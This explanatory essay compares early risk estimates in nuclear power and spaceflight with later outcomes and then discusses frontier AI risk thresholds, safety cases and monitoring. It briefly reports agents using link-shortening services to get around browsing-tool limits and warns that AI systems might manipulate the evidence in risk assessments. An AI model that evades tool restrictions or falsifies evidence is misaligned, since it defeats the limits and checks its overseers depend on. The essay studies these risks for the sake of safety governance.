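Nobody can count the failure modes missing from a risk assessment, but nuclear power and spaceflight have been around long enough to compare early risk estimates with what happened later.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how often a nuclear reactor's core would melt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over its regulatory work, published the result in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. The study could not estimate the frequency by counting past core melts, because commercial reactors of the ordinary American type had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total and none had had one.

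The study team, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, drew fault trees and event trees for two reactors. Such trees have perhaps billions of paths for a real reactor, so the team selected a fairly small number that it thought mattered. It took failure rates from reactor records where possible, then from similar equipment in other industries, and otherwise from simplified models and expert judgment. The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, uncertain by a factor of 5. According to the press release, a person living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

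After complaints from Congress, the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, called the method sound but couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. It might have been too low because of how the team treated common-cause failures, or too high because the team gave no credit to operators who improvise their way out of an accident. The reviewers were sure only that the stated uncertainty, a factor of 5, was too small, partly because the team had extended its results from two reactors to 98 others without allowing for differences between them.

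Lewis and colleagues wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing event trees and fault trees. An analyst can at best give good reasons to think the omissions are small, and the reviewers disagreed about whether the team had done so. Some thought missing accident sequences could add at most a small multiple to the total, partly because nobody had found an important new one in the three years since publication. Others expected one to be found. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the team had concluded.

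One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify confidence in a rate far below the upper limit set by experience. By the rule of three, 300 reactor-years without a core melt give an upper limit of 1 in 100 per reactor-year, which is 200 times the study's estimate. The study relied on the trees to justify an estimate below that limit.

In January 1979 the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a new policy statement. The commission no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable, and it withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary. It still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Its staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs or accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

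### What Three Mile Island showed

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then failed to close, which let cooling water escape. The indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal. The President's Commission on the accident found that the operators' training had left them unprepared, and that their mistakes turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident.

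WASH-1400 had identified the general kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. It had ranked small leaks and human errors among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect this. According to the American Nuclear Society, the accident restored the study's credibility. But Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, blame the core melt mainly on inadequate control room instruments, which the study's team had left out when it estimated the chance that emergency cooling would fail. Earlier studies, including WASH-1400, also overestimated the consequences. Pigford, a member of the President's Commission, noted in *Supplemental View* that they had suggested far more core damage and far larger releases of radioactivity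 than occurred.

Benjamin and colleagues also compared the estimate with the worldwide record. They counted three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. They attribute only Fukushima to a risk that analysts already knew about. Counting Fukushima alone gives one accident per 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction.

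This fits the idea that omissions caused the gap, but three accidents are not much evidence. Even if the prediction of 1 in 20,000 had been exactly right, there would have been a 4% chance of three or more accidents. The count is also debatable, since three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and the Chernobyl reactor had a Soviet design that the American study didn't cover.

### The Space Shuttle

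NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. According to a news story on collectSPACE, managers in the early years put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Benjamin and colleagues list two formal analyses that also disagreed widely. If each estimate had been right for every flight, the chance of losing at least two Shuttles would have been:

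| Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 120 |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 90% |

The flight record fits the engineers' figure well and practically rules out the managers' figure. Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at each stage of the program. Its published result for the first flight was 1 in 12. The news story gave slightly worse odds from NASA's internal study: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger.

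Those odds are also estimates, and they may be too pessimistic. If they were right, the 24 flights before Challenger had only a 7% chance of all returning safely.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA hadn't dealt with its main causes. It dropped in steps, after each accident exposed those causes. The estimated risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, because more debris then struck the Shuttle.

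Benjamin and colleagues adjusted Hamlin's figures to exclude what the two accidents had revealed, to find out how much an analyst could have known at the time. They concluded that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would then have shown. If the true risk was 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given about 1 in 50, which is still much closer than the managers' guess.

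Benjamin and colleagues also compared the total early risk of unmanned rockets with the known risk. The total was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers built in a hurry, and three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket. Benjamin and colleagues therefore suggest adding a margin for unknown risks. For a new technology developed under time pressure, when cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, the margin is about four times the known risk.

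This would raise the estimate for the coding agent from 0.01 to 0.05 losses a year. It is better than adding nothing, but most of the evidence for it comes from spaceflight. The rockets' total risk halved about every 40 flights, because engineers removed each cause of failure once it had appeared. AI agents may not improve this way, since a developer who replaces the model every three months may introduce new causes of failure while removing old ones.

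### What the assessments achieved anyway

The reactor study led to safety improvements before anyone knew whether its total was right. While drawing the trees for one of the two reactors, the team found that a problem with check valves, which should let water flow only one way, contributed more to the risk of a core melt than anything else. The problem was worth fixing whether the true core-melt rate was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000, and it had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978.

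Lewis and colleagues also credited the team with working out the course of many kinds of accident and with making the study of reactor safety more rational. They recommended the method even where data were poor, as long as nobody felt pressure to put a number on what couldn't be quantified.

An incomplete list of failure modes can still give a useful ranking of the items on it, but it can't show that the top item is the most important overall. Before Challenger, an analyst who underestimated the danger from the booster seals might have ranked the Shuttle's other dangers correctly and still advised NASA to spend its money on the wrong one.

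### When the argument itself may be wrong

A missing accident sequence is only one of the mistakes that can ruin a risk estimate. Analysts also rely on theories that may be false and calculations that may contain errors. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, cover all of these with one formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A risk report provides only P(X|A), the probability that the catastrophe happens (X) given that the argument for the report's estimate is sound (A).

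Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The reader should put the chance at about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported 1 in a billion. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

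A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety argument, with about 30 steps, that put the chance of a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the US, creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

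Two researchers found a flaw in the Brookhaven argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the formula needs a separate term for the risk if the argument fails.

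The added terms are guesses. If the chance of a flaw could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the result ranges from 2 in a billion to 1 in 1,000. No one should treat a number from that range as a measured risk. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are unlikely, but crude ones are enough to show that the original figure can't be accepted as it stands. To defend 1 in a billion while admitting a 1% chance of a flaw, someone would need separate evidence that the danger is well below 1 in 10 million even if the argument fails.

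An estimate of 1 in a billion can rise much further than it can fall, so it is a weak objection that a flaw could just as easily have made the estimate too high. The objection is a good one for moderate risks. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the estimate in the example would rise to about 1 in 10 million.

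We can believe a very small probability when we understand the process well enough to calculate it, as we do with a lottery. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, a physicist who helped write a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that any argument written by people contains an undiscovered mistake is far larger than that.

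Ordinary use of the coding agent puts some limit on the added term. Suppose the agent completes a year's 10 million sessions without a serious loss. The rule of three then limits the loss rate to about 3 in 10 million sessions, or 3 a year, including losses by routes nobody listed, provided someone would have noticed them. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance the layer calculation is wrong, the expected frequency is at most about 0.3 losses a year, 30 times the estimate.

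### Why an AI agent's failures are harder to list

A reactor has a fixed design, and analysts know which final event they want to prevent, so they can start from a melted core and work backward through the physical ways to overheat it. But a coding agent can run any command its permissions allow, on software its developer has never seen, and it can do harm in many unrelated ways. A list of ways to lose data would not have included the earlier cases of the false tip on a police website and the chatbot that flattered its users.

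Agents may also find failure modes missing from a list by trying to complete their tasks. Some of Anthropic's agents used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a browsing tool, whereas a pump doesn't look for another route when a valve is shut. If a developer blocks every route on the list, an agent that keeps trying to finish its task will end up using one that isn't on it, so blocking the listed routes makes the omitted ones more likely.

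The former ExxonMobil engineer writing for MIRI explains that engineers keep their lists of failure scenarios manageable by including only credible ones. In the oil industry, that means including an exploding reactor but not a meteor strike on the plant. Long experience supports that judgment in a refinery, but people still disagree about which AI scenarios are credible enough to list.

Broader categories leave out fewer failure modes. Paté-Cornell recommends analyzing classes of scenarios, because describing each scenario in more detail would produce too many to manage. The coding agent's developer could replace "deletes a database" with "makes data unusable", which would include overwriting, encryption and the slow corruption in the earlier example. But each safeguard would then no longer have a single failure probability. A backup that restores 99% of deleted databases may restore almost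 none of those that the agent corrupted a month ago.

### Finding what the list left out

Near misses are a good way to find missing failure modes, because they happen more often than accidents and do less damage. The *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with the booster seals on 14 of the 24 flights before the one on which a seal failure destroyed Challenger. No Shuttle was lost on those 24 flights, so an analyst who counted only losses would have had no reason to single out the seals.

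Developers can also test a calculation against near misses. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. The estimate for the coding agent implies that, on average, one destructive action a year will get past both the permission check and the monitor and be stopped only by the backup. If the developer finds five in a year, either the estimate is wrong or the developer has seen a result that had a 0.4% chance of being that high. Reading those five transcripts may reveal a route that was missing from the list.

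This works only for events that the developer thought to look for, so some searches should have no fixed rubric. In an open-ended audit, a person or a model reads real sessions and reports anything the user would object to. Statisticians can then estimate how much remains unseen with a formula that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total events seen

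If an audit finds 200 near misses, and 12 kinds of failure appear only once each, about 6% (12/200) of further near misses will be of a kind that nobody has seen. The developer can repeat the calculation for each new model to see whether the list of known failures is becoming more complete. But the calculation doesn't account for severity, and it is valid only if the auditors recognize the failures they see.

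A second team with a different approach can find some of the failure modes that the first missed. Ord and colleagues propose that one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that each then criticize the other's work. They also recommend independent arguments for the same conclusion, but two teams that start from the same list of failure modes won't provide them.

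Finding a failure mode helps only if somebody acts on it. Paté-Cornell describes how the crew of a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico ignored several near misses before the 2010 disaster, hoping that because the well hadn't yet failed catastrophically, it wouldn't on their watch. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting every destructive action that the backup reversed as a success, without asking why so many had to be reversed.

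## Whether frontier AI risk thresholds can rest on these estimates

Aviation and nuclear regulators decide in advance how much risk they will tolerate, and engineers must show that a design stays within that limit. Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, also set limits in advance. But most of these limits concern what a model can do, so a developer who estimates how often a model will cause harm usually has no official figure to compare the estimate with.

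### Limits on ability, misbehavior and harm

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The classification depends on what Astra can do, so OpenAI did not have to estimate how many attacks it would cause.

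A risk threshold is a stated maximum for the likelihood of a harm of given severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, an operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

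A developer can also set a limit on a measured rate of misbehavior. xAI, which develops the Grok models, did so in its August 2025 Risk Management Framework. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure.

For the invented coding agent, the limits might be:

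| Limit | Example | What a developer still wouldn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | In tests, the agent can't get around a permission check | How often it will take destructive actions that it has permission to take |
| Misbehavior rate | At most 1 session in 10,000 contains a destructive action | How many sessions there will be, and how many of those actions the safeguards will stop |
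| Risk threshold | At most one serious loss every ten years | Whether the agent meets the limit, without an estimate for every factor in the calculation |

A limit on the misbehavior rate allows more harm as use grows. If people send 10,000 restricted requests to a model that barely meets xAI's limit, it will answer about 500 of them, even if the real requests are no harder to refuse than the test requests.

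### What the laws and company policies require

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material" and could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. It doesn't say how probable a "foreseeable and material" risk must be, and neither does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written partly to comply with the law and repeats the phrase. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 would surely qualify, but a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about 1 in 100,000.

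The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to quantitative risk assessment. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may express the estimate in words, as a score or as a probability distribution. The Code doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so signatories choose their own criteria for accepting one, normally tiers of model capability with a safety margin.

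OpenAI states in its framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and from loss of control over a model. Its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. However, its published rules for accepting risk contain no maximum probability. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts may reveal more. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. This is a sensible way to handle changing failure rates. The coding agent's developer could state, for example, that its estimate no longer applies once the agent can manage backups.

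Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses capability thresholds. At each one, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" for safety, for example that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Some thresholds include numbers. The automated research threshold is met if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated AI research doubles the pace of progress. Those numbers measure ability and speed, and Anthropic does not state how low the probability of harm must be for an argument to be strong enough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar, and calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

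According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone because the total risk depends on every developer, and a careful company that stops may leave development to careless ones.

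A risk threshold for a single company doesn't limit the total risk from all companies. If ten developers each keep their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 1 in 100. Somebody has to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the developers. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice.

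### Verdicts in words

Anthropic publishes its conclusions about catastrophic risk in long reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

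By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of the best available tests.

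These headline verdicts are hard to compare with any tolerable level of risk. A rise from "very low" to "low" could mean that the estimated chance doubled or rose a hundredfold. Two readers could both endorse the report even if one takes "low" to mean 1 in a million and the other takes it to mean 1 in 100, a difference of a factor of 10,000.

The reports are still informative. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was at first skeptical of them but came to value them because Anthropic revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. The classifier gap is a good example of such information, since a developer must record failures of this kind to honestly estimate how likely a safeguard is to fail.

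Outsiders can also check the reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the part about automated research in Anthropic's February report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support calling the risk "very low", partly because of weaknesses in the analysis. The review didn't establish that the risk was higher. Without a number, METR and Anthropic could disagree about whether the risk is "very low" while holding similar beliefs about its probability.

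When a risk assessment relies on confidential evidence, readers have to trust the assessor's judgment, whether it is expressed as "low" or as 1 in 10,000. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

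### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues see risk thresholds as better in principle, because they limit the harm that society cares about. A developer can also express the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Setting the maximum risk in advance makes it harder for the developer to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the estimated risk is acceptable. Because the threshold limits only the outcome, developers can also replace safeguards that become obsolete.

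Koessler and colleagues consider current risk estimates too unreliable to be the basis for release decisions. They recommend that companies first define a tolerable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. The risk estimate should inform each choice but not determine it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey estimates for a human-caused epidemic can illustrate the procedure. Suppose that a government decides AI may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance:

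| Situation | Estimated yearly chance | Added by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% | – |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory test | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

A model would then reach the capability threshold if it matched the virologists on the test, and the required measures would be the safeguards and the screening. A company could check whether its model had reached the threshold by running the test, without re-estimating the chance of an epidemic.

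Using the expert estimates to set a capability threshold doesn't make them more accurate. If the true chance with both measures were 1%, AI would add 0.7 percentage points, and the world could exceed the risk limit even if every company met the requirements. The experts also estimated the combined effect of the two measures, but one of them is compulsory DNA screening, which an AI company can't impose. Still, setting the threshold this way lets experts debate the estimate openly before a particular release and its revenue depend on the answer.

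Capability thresholds set without estimating likelihood also have problems. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies mostly ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is. A threshold set this way can be too strict if few people are both able and willing to misuse the model. Companies may also end up controlling one danger far more tightly than another that is equally likely to kill people.

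### Tolerances and guarantees

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger role for numerical estimates. Most of its authors work at SaferAI, which developed the ransomware scenario. Under this proposal, developers would have to model how their AI could cause harm, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with tolerances fixed in advance. The paper treats a capability score as an input to this calculation, because the score doesn't show who would misuse the ability, against whom, or how much damage would follow.

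Touzet and colleagues also found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees, which are requirements that a system must meet in specified situations, however unlikely those situations are. They want the same for advanced AI, with guarantees against the most severe events.

The developer could give the coding agent access only to a copy of a customer's live database, which would guarantee that the agent can't delete the original. A model that misreads a request, follows an attacker's instructions or tries to cause damage would have no command that reaches the original. An engineer can check this by inspecting the permissions, which is far easier than running billions of sessions. The guarantee also covers causes of deletion that nobody has thought of, so it partly solves the problem of incomplete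 lists.

It applies only if the permissions work as intended, and a configuration error could undo it, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises. Restricting access also prevents useful work, since an agent that can't change the live database can't repair it.

Restricting an AI system's permissions can't prevent some harms. A chatbot needs only the ability to write text to give dangerous advice, and nobody can yet prove from a large model's internal workings that it will never write a particular kind of answer. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically. Until that research succeeds, developers can guarantee limits on what an agent has access to, but they will still need to estimate how it will behave.

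### Publishing the risk that remains

The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI thinks AI companies owe the public a numerical estimate of the risk. In mature industries, decision-makers normally receive an estimate of the risk if nobody acts, a list of proposed measures, and an estimate of the residual risk that would remain after those measures. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work, though leaders of several had suggested the danger was considerable.

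The essay gives some figures for comparison. A well-run American oil company routinely accepts, from any single source, at most very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and the astronauts know this when they agree to fly. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

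The engineer accepts that these figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey covered a whole field over an unspecified period and the oil figure covers one hazard in one year. The gap between 3 in a million and 5% is so large that a better comparison probably wouldn't close it. But the 5% is a belief, and any company's figure for extinction would be one too. The public has good reason to want to know how much risk a company thinks it is imposing, and publishing the figure would tell them, but it couldn't establish that the company had met a limit of 1 in 10,000.

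A range would be more useful than a single figure. If a company wrote that the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its models was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, readers would learn that the company couldn't show the risk was tolerable by oil refinery standards.

### Numbers chosen to pass

The main objection to numerical thresholds is that a company can adjust its assumptions until the estimate falls below the limit. Koessler and colleagues list this among the arguments against such thresholds. Even honest analysts may settle on the convenient value when several are defensible.

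Suppose that a regulator allows the coding agent to cause at most one serious loss every ten years, or 0.1 a year. The result depends on what share of the monitor's and the backup's failures have a common cause:

| Assumption about the safeguards | Serious losses per year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All fail independently | 0.01 | Passes |
| 9% of the monitor's and backup's failures have a common cause | 0.098 | Passes |
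| 10% have a common cause | 0.108 | Fails |
| All fail together as often as possible | 10 | Fails |

A developer would need about 900,000 joint tests to distinguish reliably between 9% and 10%. Without them, nobody could prove that the developer was wrong to assume 9% rather than 10%, even though that small difference determines whether the product is legal.

The regulator can reduce this problem by specifying which estimate counts. If the developer must use the highest value the evidence doesn't rule out, it needs evidence for a lower value before it can use one. This also rewards better testing. An independent auditor could choose the uncertain values, and the developer could commit to a method before seeing any results. None of these measures helps with a failure mode the assessment omits, so even an honest estimate can be far too low.

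Another worry is that a total as precise as 0.098 looks like a measurement, and managers may forget that it depends on a guess. After the Reactor Safety Study, the US nuclear regulator warned against basing decisions on such totals, and SaferAI has given the same warning.

Defenders of numbers reply, largely correctly, that verbal verdicts rest on the same estimates without stating them. A company that releases a model because the risk is "low" has judged that the probability is small enough, and it can choose a convenient word even more easily than a convenient number. If its analysts think the chance is 1 in 1,000, writing "low" doesn't reduce their uncertainty, and it makes it harder for others to see that a refinery wouldn't accept that risk.

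But the reply doesn't show that a number is accurate enough to use as a threshold. An expert can believe that a risk is "low" without being able to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, and a rule that depends on the difference would force the expert to make up a number. In that case, the company should publish the whole range and say which values come from counts, which from tests and which from opinion. Regulators can use the range to reject a plan whose lowest plausible estimate is too high, even if they can't use it to certify that a plan is safe.

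### What evidence each limit would need

Whether a developer can demonstrate compliance depends mostly on how low the limit is. The following table assumes 10 million independent uses a year and no failures during testing. In the last two rows, the event is a serious loss that every safeguard fails to prevent.

| Limit per use | Events allowed per year | Evidence that could support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
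| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | About 300 varied tests that the model can't recognize as tests |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | About 3,000 such tests, for example replays of real sessions |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | About 30,000 replays, or just over a day of monitored use |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | About 11 days of monitored use, with a measured rate of missed cases |
| 1 in a million | 10 | Almost four months of use of one unchanged version, for failures that people would certainly notice |
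| 1 in 10 million | 1 | A measured rate of 1 destructive action in 10,000 sessions, and about 3,000 tests of all the safeguards together |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | The same measured rate, and about 300,000 tests of all the safeguards together |

xAI's limits are looser than any in the table. Under the same assumptions, 59 refusals in a row would support a limit of 1 in 20, and five honest answers in a row would support a limit of 1 in 2. Such limits are easy to verify because they permit so much misbehavior.

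A limit of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for many kinds of ordinary misbehavior, since deployment simulation has already forecast rates of that size, often to within a factor of 2. Below about 1 in 100,000, errors by the judge and clusters of similar sessions seriously hinder estimation. A developer that replaces its model every three months can't verify a limit of 1 in a million through ordinary use, because each version runs only 2.5 million sessions.

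The estimates in the last two rows appear to avoid this barrier by multiplying two measured rates. The multiplication is valid even if the safeguards share weaknesses, because the joint tests measure how often all the safeguards fail on the same action. But the result applies only to destructive actions like those tested.

No row covers attackers. A limit for them could set the minimum effort an attack must take, such as no universal jailbreak in 3,000 expert hours, but this wouldn't limit how many attacks succeed per year.

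The table also cannot support a limit on catastrophes. A limit of 1 in a billion per use allows one event per century at 10 million uses a year, but one every day at a billion uses a day. A regulator concerned about deaths therefore has to set the limit per year or per model and then convert it to a rate per use, which requires a forecast of how much people will use the model.

### Safety cases

OpenAI has begun to work toward justifying its decisions in another way, with safety cases like those Waymo already uses for its driverless cars. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior. Full safety cases are OpenAI's long-term goal, but it acknowledges that they are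 hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability can bring new behavior.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company applies the idea. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This lets the company demand different evidence at each stage. For example, replays of internal sessions might justify use by staff but not release to millions of people, some of whom will attack the model.

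A safety case can include a frequency without depending on it entirely. The coding agent's developer might argue that the agent's permissions keep it out of most databases, that joint tests put an upper bound on losses from the rest, and that staff can stop every session within a minute. A critic can challenge each claim separately. If someone finds a flaw in the permissions, the developer knows which part of the argument has failed. With only a single figure, such as 0.01 losses a year, the developer wouldn't know that.

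Touzet and colleagues warn that safety cases are no substitute for risk modeling, because they don't aim to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity. A persuasive safety case could omit the most dangerous route to harm. Anthropic also warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might manipulate the evidence, so a safety case would need to explain why its readers can trust the data.

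### A limit based on text prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text. The measure is called perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

Perplexity is calculated from the probability p that a model gives to each token that actually comes next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If this is a natural logarithm, the perplexity is very close to 2. Companies would not go beyond the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

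Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a value for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty for companies that exceed it.

Perplexity is attractive as a pass mark because a company can measure it far more precisely than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But it is harder to compare across companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), David Manheim objected that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give the word "database" a probability of 1 in 16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16, but if the other splits it into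 "data" and "base" and gives each part a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4. Companies could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character on the same text.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the perplexity measure describes a model before reinforcement learning, which then teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Changing the units wouldn't solve this. A limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable, and companies could respond by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls the measure an excellent research tool, and he published Anthropic's own results in reply to OpenAI's.

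A perplexity limit is a capability threshold, and nobody has shown how to convert it into a frequency of harm. Two models with the same perplexity could misbehave at very different rates after different training. Perplexity could still determine when a company must stop and gather evidence, but the company would need other measurements to decide when it may continue. If the milestone for continuing is a monitor that reliably detects misbehavior, the company would need to measure, among other things, how often the monitor misses it. OpenAI could not yet measure this confidently for its own coding agents in open-ended use.
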